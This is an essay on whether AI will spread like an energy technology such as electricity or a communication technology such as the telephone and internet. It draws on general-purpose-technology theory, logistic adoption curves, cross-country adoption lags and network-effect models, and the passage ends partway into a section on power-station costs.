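# Does AI Spread Like an Energy Technology or a Communication Technology?

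## Energy, communication and the question about AI

Most inventions stay in the industry that first used them, but a few spread through nearly the whole economy. Steam engines and electricity did so by supplying power, and the telegraph, the telephone and the internet by carrying messages. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do the same, and people who forecast its spread usually reason from one of these earlier cases.

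Forecasts of how AI will spread depend heavily on which earlier technology forecasters compare it to. Electricity took about four decades to spread through American factories after the first central power stations opened. Forecasters who reason from that history, including proponents of the view that AI is a "normal technology", expect firms to deploy AI gradually, leaving time to retrain workers and write rules as harms appear. The commercial internet went from a novelty to a standard office tool in a few years. Forecasters who start from that case expect most of the deployment, and most of the mistakes, to happen before legislators have agreed on what to regulate.

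Steam and electricity are energy technologies because their main benefit is power or heat. The telephone and the internet are communication technologies because their main benefit is moving information between people or firms. Whether AI behaves like either family depends first on what the technologies in the wider group have in common.

### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named the group "general-purpose technologies" in a 1995 paper on "engines of growth". In their account, a general-purpose technology has three properties: most sectors can use it, it keeps improving, which keeps lowering its users' costs, and it prompts further invention in the sectors that use it.

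These technologies differ from merely useful ones because they lead to further invention. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe a feedback loop in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. A better core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, those industries invent more around it, and their inventions spur its makers to improve it again. Economists call the users' part of this work co-invention. It includes new products and new ways of organising, such as the factory layouts engineers devised once each machine had its own electric motor.

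No sharp line separates general purpose technologies from others. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, remark that most technologies have each of the three properties to some degree. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, judge that the electronic computer clearly was not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, though the date of the change is debatable. They deliberately leave economic upheaval out of the definition because lasers, which shops, hospitals and observatories all use, fitted into the existing economy with little reorganisation. So a forecaster cannot infer from the label alone how much has to change around a technology, or how long the change will take.

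Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is a general-purpose technology, but concede in a footnote that it might instead extend the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, or might not qualify at all. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, called the label premature and probably wrong. They saw AI as a system of algorithms, computing power, data and problem settings, each with its own suppliers and markets, and therefore closer to infrastructure than to a single technology. They based part of their case on the AI then available, which they described as tied to one task at a time. Most of that part no longer applies to generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, assessed generative AI against the three properties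 and concluded that it looks like a general-purpose technology, and also like a tool that makes research itself more productive. The comparison with infrastructure holds up better, since a frontier model still depends on chips, data centres and power supplies that few companies can pay for.

### Power, messages or prediction

Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, it remains unclear which earlier one it will resemble, and the economics literature helps less than its size would suggest. Agrawal and colleagues criticize economists for concentrating on what general-purpose technologies share, above all the cost of co-invention. That research helps explain why large firms and firms in big cities tend to adopt advanced tools early, since they have the money and nearby expertise to invent around them. But the benefits differ from one technology to the next. Steam provided a new source of power,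 the internet made communication cheap, and AI, on their account, makes prediction cheap, in the statistical sense of using available information to fill in missing information.

The benefit matters because it determines who wants the technology and for what. When a process gets cheaper, people use it more, and how much more depends on the elasticity of demand. Thomas Watson of IBM allegedly put world demand for computers at five, which would mean he expected cheap arithmetic to find almost no new uses. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the internet and to a hospital system for predicting heart attacks. Businesses outside the big cities adopted the internet for email and browsing somewhat more readily than urban businesses did, and the hospital system could create conflict between doctors and administrators.

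"Prediction" suits the AI they had in mind, such as search ranking, fraud detection and diagnosis. It also technically describes a chatbot, since a language model works by predicting the next word. But a lawyer who has a chatbot draft a contract wants a document rather than a forecast, and it is hard to predict who will buy AI from a description that leaves out what buyers want.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar sort the technologies differently, by class. Carlaw and Lipsey's *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with Co-Existing GPTs* summarises the scheme, whose classes include materials, information and communication technologies, power sources, transport equipment and forms of organisation such as the factory. Technologies of the same class typically compete, as electricity did with steam and steam with the water wheel, while those of different classes often complement each other. This suggests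 classifying a new technology by what it replaces. By that test, AI is very different from an energy technology such as the dynamo. It replaces no power source, and its data centres use a lot of electricity. It competes instead with search engines, other software and, most contentiously, people.

The historian Alexander Field asked whether steam, electricity and computing have enough history in common to justify a single category. Bekar and colleagues answer that every theory leaves out detail, and that the category has proved useful in models of growth. That is a fair defence for growth theory, but a weaker one for forecasting the spread of AI, because the omitted details include whatever distinguishes the spread of power from the spread of messages. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book in which the three economists set out their scheme, Mokyr (2006) raised a narrower doubt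 about the printing press. Electrical power goes into the making of many other goods, he argued, while a press only reproduces information. AI fits both sides of his distinction. A chatbot's answer to a curious reader is a finished product, like a printed page, but the same model used in a payroll system or a drug laboratory is an input, like a motor.

Others group AI with print. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) observe that writing, print and internet search give people access to what others have recorded. Large models do the same with the text and images they were trained on. Markets and bureaucracies also condense scattered information into usable summaries, such as a price, which lets a buyer act without knowing how the goods were made. Large models condense and rearrange information too, on the scale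 of a whole written culture. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four co-authors, writes on his website (CRS 2025) that the test for belonging to this group is whether a technology changes how people pass culture on. Steam and electricity affected culture without changing that process, so Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues expect large models to have markedly different effects.

The article also holds that large models are not agents and that building bigger ones will not make them so. That claim has held up poorly. Baily and colleagues describe agents, built on large models, that work towards broad goals and modify and test software on their own. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), which is sympathetic to the cultural view, gives an older example, the Go program AlphaGo. It played a move, known as Move 37, that by its own estimate a human would choose one time in ten thousand,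 and it found the move by playing against itself rather than by copying people. Unlike a printing press, which only reproduces what people have written, AI can do some of the work itself as well as carry the record of other people's work, so it partly resembles an electric motor.

AI may well belong to neither family, but a forecaster does not need to settle that, because "spreads like electricity" combines several separate claims. They concern how fast users adopt the technology, whether each user gains when others join, what a supplier must build before serving the next customer, how much of their own work customers must reorganise, who profits, and where a regulator can step in. AI could resemble the internet on some of these and electricity on others.

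### Starting the clock

Comparisons of how fast technologies spread often go wrong because people start counting at different moments. Invention is the first working version, a product is something a customer can buy, and diffusion is the spread among users after that. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and New York had a large central power station by 1882. But Jovanovic and Rousseau begin the electrical era in 1894, when by their estimate electricity supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Counting from the bulb instead adds fifteen years to the time electricity took to spread. For AI, the count could start in 2017, with the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, or in late 2022, with ChatGPT. That five-year gap is a large part of AI's short record.

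Technologies also reach some countries later than others. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) followed twenty-five major technologies over two centuries and found that the adoption lags of poor countries had moved closer to those of rich ones, but that the gap in how widely the technologies were eventually used had grown.

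That result is a reason not to treat a technology's arrival as a measure of its use. Economists separate the extensive margin (how many people or firms use a technology at all) from the intensive margin (how much each of them uses it). Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, illustrate the difference with payment cards. Card transactions per head equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, and either factor can change without the other. They also measure differences in intensity in years. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a 41-year gap even though both countries had electricity.

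Far more workers have tried AI than use it every day. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Either number is a reasonable measure of how far AI has spread, and an argument about timelines can depend entirely on which one a writer quotes.

### The logistic curve

For the extensive margin, the usual description is an S-shaped path called the logistic curve:

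F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K and climbs fastest. The growth rate r sets the steepness, and exp is the exponential function. While adopters are few, their number grows by a proportion of roughly r each year. As F rises, that proportional growth falls to r(1 − F/K), reaching zero at the ceiling.

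Several mechanisms produce this shape. In epidemic models, people learn about a technology from those who already have it, so the news spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to tell. In other models, firms differ in the costs and returns of adoption, and each adopts when its returns exceed its costs. A good fit to the curve therefore does not show which mechanism is at work.

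To compare technologies one needs a single measure of speed, and the common choice is the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. It follows from the formula in a few lines. Set F(t) equal to pK, where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. Then 1 + exp(−r(t − t0)) = 1/p, which rearranges to

t = t0 + (1/r) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, and for p = 0.1 it is −ln 9. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one removes t0 and leaves

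10-to-90 time = 2 × ln 9 / r = ln 81 / r ≈ 4.39 / r

The measure does not depend on the ceiling either, so it gives the speed of a technology's spread but not its final level or starting date.

| Growth rate r (per year) | Early doubling time (ln 2 / r) | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 years | 88 years |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 44 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 9 years |

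The 10% and 90% marks are a convention. Levinson shows in *The 'b's' Knees* that other standard rules for dating the rapid phase of a logistic curve amount to choosing different marks. One rule, based on the curve's third derivative, dates the phase from about 21% to 79%. On a curve with r = 0.1, that stretch lasts 26 years, against 44 for the usual measure, so two writers using the same data could differ by 18 years on how long the rapid phase lasted.

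A more serious problem for AI is that early adoption data do not show where the curve will level off. Well before the midpoint, the formula is approximately K × exp(r(t − t0)), so a later midpoint (t0) can exactly offset a higher ceiling (K). A technology that will reach a fifth of all firms can therefore have the same early figures as one that will reach nearly all of them.

The slow start can also take longer than the climb from 10% to 90%. In a simulated economy, Carlaw and Lipsey chose a growth rate of 0.07 and a midpoint 100 years after invention, so a new technology reaches 90% of its potential after about 130 years. By the formula above, it takes 69 years to reach 10% and another 63 to reach 90%. These are model settings rather than measurements, but they show how a 10-to-90 time can leave out more than half of the time from invention to 90%.

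*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that when it counted how much people used a technology (the intensive margin), the technology's spread no longer followed a logistic path. Intuitively, the share of households with electricity, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, but connected households went on finding new things to plug in.

### Computers before the internet

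Jovanovic and Rousseau also report that electricity spread faster than information technology in the United States. This seems to contradict the popular view that energy technologies spread slowly and communication technologies spread quickly, but by information technology they mean computers. They measure computer equipment and software as a share of the capital stock, and they date the start of the era to 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor. For most of the period they cover, the typical business computer calculated and kept records, and few were connected to anything outside the firm. Agrawal and colleagues treat computing as a fall in the cost of arithmetic and the internet as a fall in the cost of communication. By that distinction, the slow spread of computers is not evidence about telephones or the internet.

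The categories used in the sources make the confusion easy. The Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar scheme puts information and communication technologies in a single class. Jovanovic and Rousseau observe that the value of information technology to each user came to depend much more on other users after the internet arrived, so what they were measuring changed partway through the series. They also measure electricity as a share of factory horsepower, which can approach 100%, but computers as a share of all capital, including buildings and vehicles, which cannot. They acknowledge the difference in scale and compare the shapes of the curves. Electricity is also hard to classify, since it powered the telegraph long before it powered factories.

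Any comparison therefore needs a separate category for computers, and AI is a further reason to include one. AI may resemble the office computer of the 1980s more than the telephone or the dynamo, except that its customers already own the machines and connections they need to use it.

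## How fast energy and communication technologies spread

The popular belief that energy technologies spread slowly and communication technologies spread quickly rests mainly on two cases, electric motors in factories and the internet in offices. These cases are most of a century apart, and the way firms buy and install equipment changed a lot in that time. A fair test would compare energy and communication technologies from the same period, using the same measure of how fast they spread.

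### Years between invention and arrival

The widest set of cases comes from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). They estimated adoption lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanical spindles of 1779 to fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. They added wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network to an existing historical dataset.

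Records of use often begin well after a technology has arrived, so the lags are estimates. The method goes back to a 2010 paper by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, and works from the shape of a country's later usage. In simplified form, the equation is

y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, measured for example in kilowatt-hours or telephones. τ is the year the technology was invented, and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. The other letters are constants. The full equation also accounts for national income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

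The logarithm makes usage climb steeply just after a technology arrives and then bend towards a steady trend. If c equals 1, for instance, the last term adds about 20% a year to growth five years after arrival but only 2% a year fifty years after. The sharpness of the bend at a given date therefore indicates how long ago the technology arrived. A country that adopts on time but uses the technology sparingly has a lower value of a, which shifts the whole curve down without changing its bend, so late arrival can be distinguished from light use.

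Fink and colleagues kept estimates for 1,275 of 2,233 country-technology pairs, or 57%. They discarded estimates that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention or that failed a standard test of statistical significance. The significance test probably removed quick adopters more often than slow ones, because a lag close to zero is hard to distinguish from zero.

Across all the data kept for analysis, the mean lag was 41 years. On average, the telegraph and the telephone each took 51 years to reach a country, and electricity took 49. This two-year difference is small compared with the variation between countries, which had a standard deviation of 21 years for electricity and about 35 for the other two. These figures therefore show no sign that communication technologies spread between countries faster than electricity did in the nineteenth century.

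Among inventions after 1950, communication technologies spread faster than energy technologies. Solar power took 56 years, electric cars 37 and wind power 23, while mobile phones took 14, the internet 6 and 4G 2. On these figures, the popular belief that communication technologies spread faster holds for recent inventions but not for those of Edison's time.

### The kind of technology or its date

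Newer technologies of all kinds have tended to arrive sooner. Fink and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention and found that the lag was about 1.1% shorter for each later year. Year of invention alone accounted for 47% of the variation. Comin and colleagues similarly found in 2006 that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

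The regression makes it possible to work out what lag each technology should have had if only its date mattered.

| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag (years) | Lag expected from date alone (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 66 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 42 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
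| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

The telephone and electricity both took about ten years longer to spread than the equation predicts. This difference means little, because an equation in logarithms predicts a typical lag, which is usually somewhat below the mean. The differences for solar power and electric cars are too large to dismiss that way. Mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars make the cleanest comparison because all three are dated to 1973, and electric cars took more than twice as long as the other two.

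In 1973, General Motors built a prototype of a small city car and showed it at a symposium, but the data on electric cars start in 2010. The estimated lags have a standard deviation of just one year across 21 countries, so electric cars arrived in nearly all of them around 2010. This suggests that adoption was held up until carmakers produced an electric car worth buying. If the technology had spread slowly from country to country, the lags would vary much more.

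Solar power has the same problem. Its lag is counted from an invention, the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, while 4G's is counted from a product that customers could already buy, a commercial service in Norway in 2009. 4G was also an upgrade to an industry that already had masts, licences and subscribers. Counted from 1973, like mobile phones in general, its lag would be 38 years, one more than that of electric cars. 1973 isn't a reasonable starting date for 4G, but the result shows how much the contrast depends on which date is chosen.

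The measures also differ. Fink and colleagues measured solar and wind power by the electricity generated, but mobile networks by the number of people living within reach of a signal, whether or not they owned a phone. An operator can cover a city with masts before it has any customers there. The equivalent measure for electricity would be the number of people living near a power line. The estimates for second-generation (2G) networks are also based on limited data, since the records begin nine years after launch and only 23 of 110 countries passed the quality tests.

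Wind power is probably the fairest energy technology to compare with the mobile phone. Measured by actual output and counted from 1978, when a large turbine in Denmark reliably generated power, wind took 23 years, compared with 14 for mobile phones and personal computers. That gap is much smaller than the gap for solar power, and part of it may not be specific to energy. A wind farm sells the same electricity as a coal plant, so buyers had little reason to switch until wind was cheap or governments favoured it, whereas a mobile phone did something no earlier phone could do.

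Some technologies outside communication also had short lags. Kidney transplants, which date from the same year as the solar cell, took 14 years to reach the average country. The steelmaking process that blows oxygen through molten iron, which dates from 1950, also took 14 years.

Fink and colleagues also report that lags have shortened much faster since 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% before. But the only inventions after 1990 in their data are the 2G, 3G and 4G networks. Without any recent energy technologies, the data cannot show whether new technologies in general now arrive sooner or only new generations of mobile networks do.

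The internet's short lag holds up better against these objections than 4G's does, since 43 of 45 countries passed the tests. Even so, a lag of six years from 1983 means the internet reached the average country in about 1989, several years before the commercial internet. The best long records of how quickly people took up a technology once it had arrived are American.

### Electric motors and computers in industry

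Jovanovic and Rousseau measured the spread of electricity from 1894 and of computers from 1971. They found that electrification levelled off after about 35 years, in 1929, while computer equipment and software were still gaining share when the data ended, 32 years after their start. Adoption of electricity had stopped accelerating by about 1905, some 11 years in, whereas adoption of computers kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years in.

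Electricity also spread more evenly across industries than computers did. All 15 manufacturing industries studied electrified in the same few decades, with rapid adoption between 1899 and 1919. By 1975, the leading tenth of sectors already had more than 5% of their capital in computers and software, while some others made no serious start until after 1985.

That comparison favours electricity somewhat. The electricity figures cover only manufacturing, where every firm needed power to turn machines, while the computer figures cover 62 sectors. Factories are more alike than banks and coal mines. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that electricity may have been more profitable, or that computer prices were falling so fast that firms gained by waiting.

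Their evidence still weakens the popular belief. Electricity replaced steam in factories within about a generation, in an economy without computers, motorways or, at first, a national power grid. But most of the computers in their data were not connected to a network, so the telephone is a better communication technology to compare with electricity.

### Electric light and telephones at home

The telephone dates from 1876 and the first commercial central power station in the United States from 1882, so the two are nearly the same age. Both needed a wire to every house. Edison's station on Pearl Street in New York began with 59 customers and had more than 500 by 1884, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The telephone was also rare in its early decades. The United States had about 18 lines for every thousand people in 1900, according to PBS's *Telephones*, so very few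 homes can have had one.

Electricity then spread much faster than the telephone. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that nearly 70% of households had electric service by 1929. That year, 41.6% had a telephone, according to the Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The telephone did not reach 70% until about 1954, 25 years after electricity.

The Depression widened the gap between electricity and telephones. The share of homes with a telephone fell every year from 1929 to 1933, down to 31.3%, so roughly one in four households with a phone gave it up. The share did not pass its 1929 level until 1942. Electric service stopped spreading in 1929 but resumed a few years later, and the 1940 census found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes, though counting homes with electric lights is not quite the same as counting connections. Telephones reached that level around 1960.

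A likely reason is that a family short of money could cancel the telephone and borrow a neighbour's, but few people wanted to go back to oil lamps. Jovanovic and Rousseau say the cost of wiring slowed the spread of electricity, especially in rural areas. They also note that affordable electrical appliances began to appear only after 1915, so until then a connection gave a household little besides light.

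The telephone is not typical of its family, however. *Selected Communications Media* tracks radio and television over the same decades.

| Year | Homes with telephone | Homes with radio | Homes with television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 40.9% | 39% | n/a |
| 1940 | 36.9% | 73% | n/a |
| 1950 | 61.8% | 91% | 9.0% |
| 1960 | 78.3% | 94% | 87.1% |
| 1970 | 90.5% | 99% | 95.3% |

Radio nearly doubled its share of homes in the same decade that the telephone's share fell. Television went from 9% of homes in 1950 to 90% in 1962, while the telephone took 50 years to go from 35% to 90.5%. All three carry information, so something else must explain the difference. A household bought a radio or television once, and the broadcast reached it through the air at no extra cost to the station. A telephone required a wire to the house and a monthly bill. Cable television also required both, and it spread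 more like the telephone. It reached 6.7% of homes with a television by 1970 and 68% by 2000, when it had almost stopped growing.

Television also benefited from the earlier spread of electricity. By 1950 most American homes had it, so a new set only had to be plugged in. The internet similarly relied on existing telephone lines and computers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares household technologies by counting from the first usable product, which it dates to 1896 for electricity, 1977 for the personal computer and 1995 for the commercial internet. Household internet access reached roughly 40 to 45% in about five years, while personal computers took about 22 years to reach that level and electric service about 26. The internet spread fastest by this measure, but mainly to homes that had acquired computers over the previous two decades.

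### Fitting two curves

The two cases behind the popular belief are also useful examples of calculating the 10-to-90 time, because the calculation is simple and goes wrong for one of them.

With p again standing for the share of the ceiling reached, the logistic formula can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r × (t − t0)

The left-hand side rises by r every year, so two observations are enough to find r if the ceiling is known. For now, we assume the ceiling is 100%.

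In the horsepower figures that Jovanovic and Rousseau plot, electric motors supplied roughly 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and half of it around 1920. The left-hand side is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 at the first date and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 at the second. It rose by 2.94 in 21 years, so

r = 2.94 / 21 = 0.14

10-to-90 time = 4.39 / 0.14 ≈ 31 years

A curve with two free parameters can be made to pass exactly through any two points, so testing it takes a third. This curve reaches 10% in 1904. Esposito and Zhang put electric motors at a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line of 1896, which is also 1904.

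For the internet they give 16% of employed Americans using it at work in 1997 and 42% in 2001. The left-hand side goes from −1.66 to −0.32 in four years, so

r = 1.34 / 4 = 0.33

10-to-90 time = 4.39 / 0.33 ≈ 13 years

On this evidence, the internet spread at work more than twice as fast as the electric motor. But the curve predicts that 59% of workers would be using the internet by 2003, while Esposito and Zhang report 42%. That is the same share as in 2001, so growth seems to have stopped.

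The share of US workers who used the internet at work kept rising between 2001 and 2003, although the figure cited for both years is 42%. The 2001 figure comes from *The Digital Workplace*, a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), and covers employed people aged 25 and over. The 2003 figure covers all workers aged 16 and over, and younger workers used the internet less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) reports both groups for both years. The share rose from 41.4% to 44.9% among workers aged 25 and over, and from 38.3% to 41.7% among all workers.

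Growth therefore slowed sharply but did not stall, and the curve still missed by about 14 points. The estimated speed depends heavily on which surveys one uses. Between August 2000 and September 2001, internet use at work among people aged 25 and over rose from 26.1% to 41.7%, which alone implies a 10-to-90 time of about 7 years. The next two years alone imply about 64 years. NTIA notes that the wording of the question changed somewhat between 1997 and 2001, so some of the jump may come from the questionnaire. The dot-com boom also ended in this period, which may explain some of the slowdown.

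The larger mistake was probably setting the ceiling too high. In 2003 only 58.6% of workers aged 25 and over used a computer at work. Two-thirds of managers and professionals used the internet on the job, compared with 14% of production and transport workers. The ceiling in the formula should count only potential users, and a forklift driver without a computer was not one, however good the internet became. With a lower ceiling, the same two observations from 1997 and 2001 give quite different curves.

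| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate r | 10-to-90 time | Predicted use in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of workers | 0.33 | 13 years | 59% |
| 58% (about the share using a computer) | 0.48 | 9 years | 51% |
| 46% | 0.74 | 6 years | 45% |

All three curves pass exactly through 16% and 42%. Only the last comes close to actual adoption by 2003, and a forecaster would have had to guess its 46% ceiling in advance. It also gives the internet a shorter 10-to-90 time than the original fit did, because a lower ceiling leaves less growth to complete. A short 10-to-90 time can therefore be a sign that a technology is about to run out of people who are easy to win over.

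The ceiling was also rising. The share of American workers using a computer grew from 25% in 1984 to 56% in 2003, for which the same formula gives a 10-to-90 time of about 62 years. The internet first spread among people who already used a computer at work, and by 2001 it had reached nearly three-quarters of them. Further growth then depended partly on employers giving computers to more workers, which they had been doing slowly for two decades, so a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can't represent both stages.

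Factory electrification avoided this problem partly because every factory needed power. The figures also differ in that the factory ones measure the amount of use, while the internet ones measure only whether people used it. The internet surveys asked whether a worker went online at all, so someone who checked email once a day counted the same as someone who worked online all day. A factory that installed one small motor added only that motor's horsepower to the total. If the internet figures also measured the amount of use, the internet's spread would look slower and the gap between 31 years and 13 would narrow, though the amount can't be calculated from these surveys.

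## Why users join and what it costs to serve them

Radio overtook the telephone in American homes partly because a radio was useful on the day a family bought it, whether or not the neighbours had one, while a telephone could only reach other people with telephones. Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Network effects make some technologies hard to start. Once people want a technology, its spread also depends on how much the supplier spends to serve each additional customer.

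### Critical mass

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, published the standard model in 1974, while thinking about how a telephone company might launch a video-calling service. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) reprints the paper with a guide to its argument.

Suppose people differ in how much they value calls, and give each person a number w, spread evenly across the population between 0 and 1. A subscription is worth w × n to that person, where n is the share of the population that subscribes. The keenest people join first, so when a share n has joined, the least keen subscriber has w = 1 − n. The most that this marginal subscriber will pay is therefore

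p = n(1 − n)

While the network is small, the price the company can charge rises as people join, because the value each newcomer adds for everyone outweighs the need to attract less keen customers. The price peaks at 0.25, when half the population has joined, and then falls.

At a price of 0.16, the equation has two solutions, n = 0.2 and n = 0.8. If the company has signed up 25% of the population, a subscription is worth 0.25 × w, so the 36% of people with w above 0.64 want one. Once 36% have joined, 56% want a subscription, then 71%, then 78%, and growth stops at 80%. If the company has signed up only 19%, just 16% of people think the service is worth its price, and when the others leave, the network becomes too small to be worth the price to anyone. The critical mass is therefore 20%, the size the network must exceed to grow by itself instead of shrinking to nothing.

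A product that is useful on its own is worth w to a person, however many others have it. If a share n of people buy it, the marginal buyer pays p = 1 − n. A price of 0.16 therefore attracts 84% of people, and the product doesn't need to reach a critical mass first.

| Price | Critical mass for the telephone | Share the telephone then reaches | Share a stand-alone product reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
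| 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.21 | 30% | 70% | 79% |
| 0.24 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| 0.30 | cannot start | 0% | 70% |

At low prices, the two products end up with almost the same number of users, and the network effect matters mainly at the start. Above a price of 0.25, the telephone cannot keep any users. Schmalensee notes that this happens even though three-quarters of people would pay more than 0.25 if everyone else were connected.

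Rohlfs suggested two ways for a company to get past the critical mass. It could give the service away for a limited time to a carefully chosen group, or charge a low introductory price and raise it as the network grew. In his example, no subscriber leaves as long as the price stays below n(1 − n) and never rises faster, in percentage terms, than the number of subscribers. He warned that such a promotion could be ruinously expensive. A real company also would not know in advance whether enough people would want the service.

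The simple model's least realistic assumption is that people care only about how many others subscribe. Most people call a few relatives, friends and suppliers, so a small group who all want to reach each other can sustain their own network. Schmalensee's example is Facebook, which launched through universities, where students already knew one another. The telephone probably started in a similar way, among the doctors and shopkeepers of particular towns. It was growing in 1900, when the share of people who subscribed was still far below the model's critical mass.

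### Electric light, email and chatbots

Electric light fits the stand-alone case, since a household's lamps are no brighter when its neighbours have them too. Jovanovic and Rousseau still describe electricity as having a network effect, because running cables into a neighbourhood was more profitable when more residents signed up. That effect is on the supplier's side, and the same arithmetic explains why it is easier to overcome than a network effect among users.

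Suppose an electricity company spends 0.16 per household to wire a street, whether or not each household connects. If a share n connects at a price of 1 − n, revenue per household is n(1 − n), so the company breaks even when 20% or 80% connect, the same shares as for the telephone. But the electricity company can borrow the money, wire the whole street and charge 0.20 from the first day. Each household decides for itself, so 80% connect and the company covers its costs. A telephone company that did the same would get no customers, because no household would pay until the others had.

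Email, like the telephone, becomes more useful as more people use it. *A Short Survey of Network Economics* (Shy, 2010) gives email and the fax machine as examples of this effect, and cites research on American fax sales from 1979 to 1992. That research found that demand surged in the late 1980s, more because the growing number of machines made each one more useful than because prices fell. Email had an easier start than Rohlfs's video calls would have had, because offices and universities already had groups of people who needed to write to each other. Once email providers used the same standards, a new provider did not need a critical mass of its own, because its customers could write to other providers' customers.

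A chatbot is more like the lamp, because someone can use one to rewrite a letter or check a calculation even if nobody else uses one. Its makers therefore never faced the start-up problem that worried Rohlfs, which is one reason to expect chatbots to spread faster at first than the telephone did. But a chatbot also lacks the feedback that takes a network from 36% to 71% with no change in price or quality, so its makers have to improve the product or lower its price to win over reluctant users.

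Without network effects, it is also harder for an early leader to keep its customers. Schmalensee argues that even with them, a lead does not last when switching is easy and people can use several services at once, as when Facebook overtook MySpace. Business customers appear to switch AI suppliers fairly readily. In September 2026, the chief economist of Ramp, a corporate spending platform, said that OpenAI was gaining share from Anthropic by charging less (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

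### Agent protocols and user data

AI may be gaining network effects through agents that work with other software. The two most important shared standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A2A, which Google donated to the Linux Foundation, lets agents exchange tasks with each other. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) calls the MCP link vertical and the A2A link horizontal.

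MCP produces an indirect network effect, like the one between computers and software. As more people use agents, more companies make their products accessible to agents, which makes agents more useful even though their users don't interact with each other. This effect already seems substantial. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) counts over 1,000 community-contributed integrations, and *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports more than 110 million downloads a month. The download figure overstates the number of users, though, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

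A2A could produce a direct network effect, as the telephone did. A purchasing agent that can negotiate with suppliers' agents becomes more useful as more suppliers have them. By mid-2026, more than 150 organisations supported A2A and the big cloud platforms had built it in. But an organisation can support a standard long before its agents do much business with other organisations' agents, so this support does not show whether A2A has reached critical mass.

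Both protocols are open, which limits what a supplier can gain from them. A tool connected through MCP can work with agents built on rival models, much as email works across providers. The network effect therefore encourages people to use agents in general more than it ties them to one company's agents.

User data is the other candidate. More users can produce more conversations to learn from, which lead to a better model and then to more users. Search engines have benefited from this kind of loop, but several things weaken it for chatbots. Users benefit from each other's data only after the company trains on it, developers can pay experts to write better examples, and rivals can train on the leader's answers. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter in May 2026, rated the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 close to the level that OpenAI's GPT-5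 had reached the previous August. OpenAI was less than a year ahead of a model that anyone can download, even though ChatGPT had a far larger audience.

### Spreading the cost of a power station

A power station costs about the same to own whether it runs all day or for an hour. For most of the industry's history, owners had no cheap way to store electricity, so they had to build enough capacity for the busiest moment of the year and recover the cost from sales over the whole year. The load factor is a plant's average use divided by its maximum capacity.

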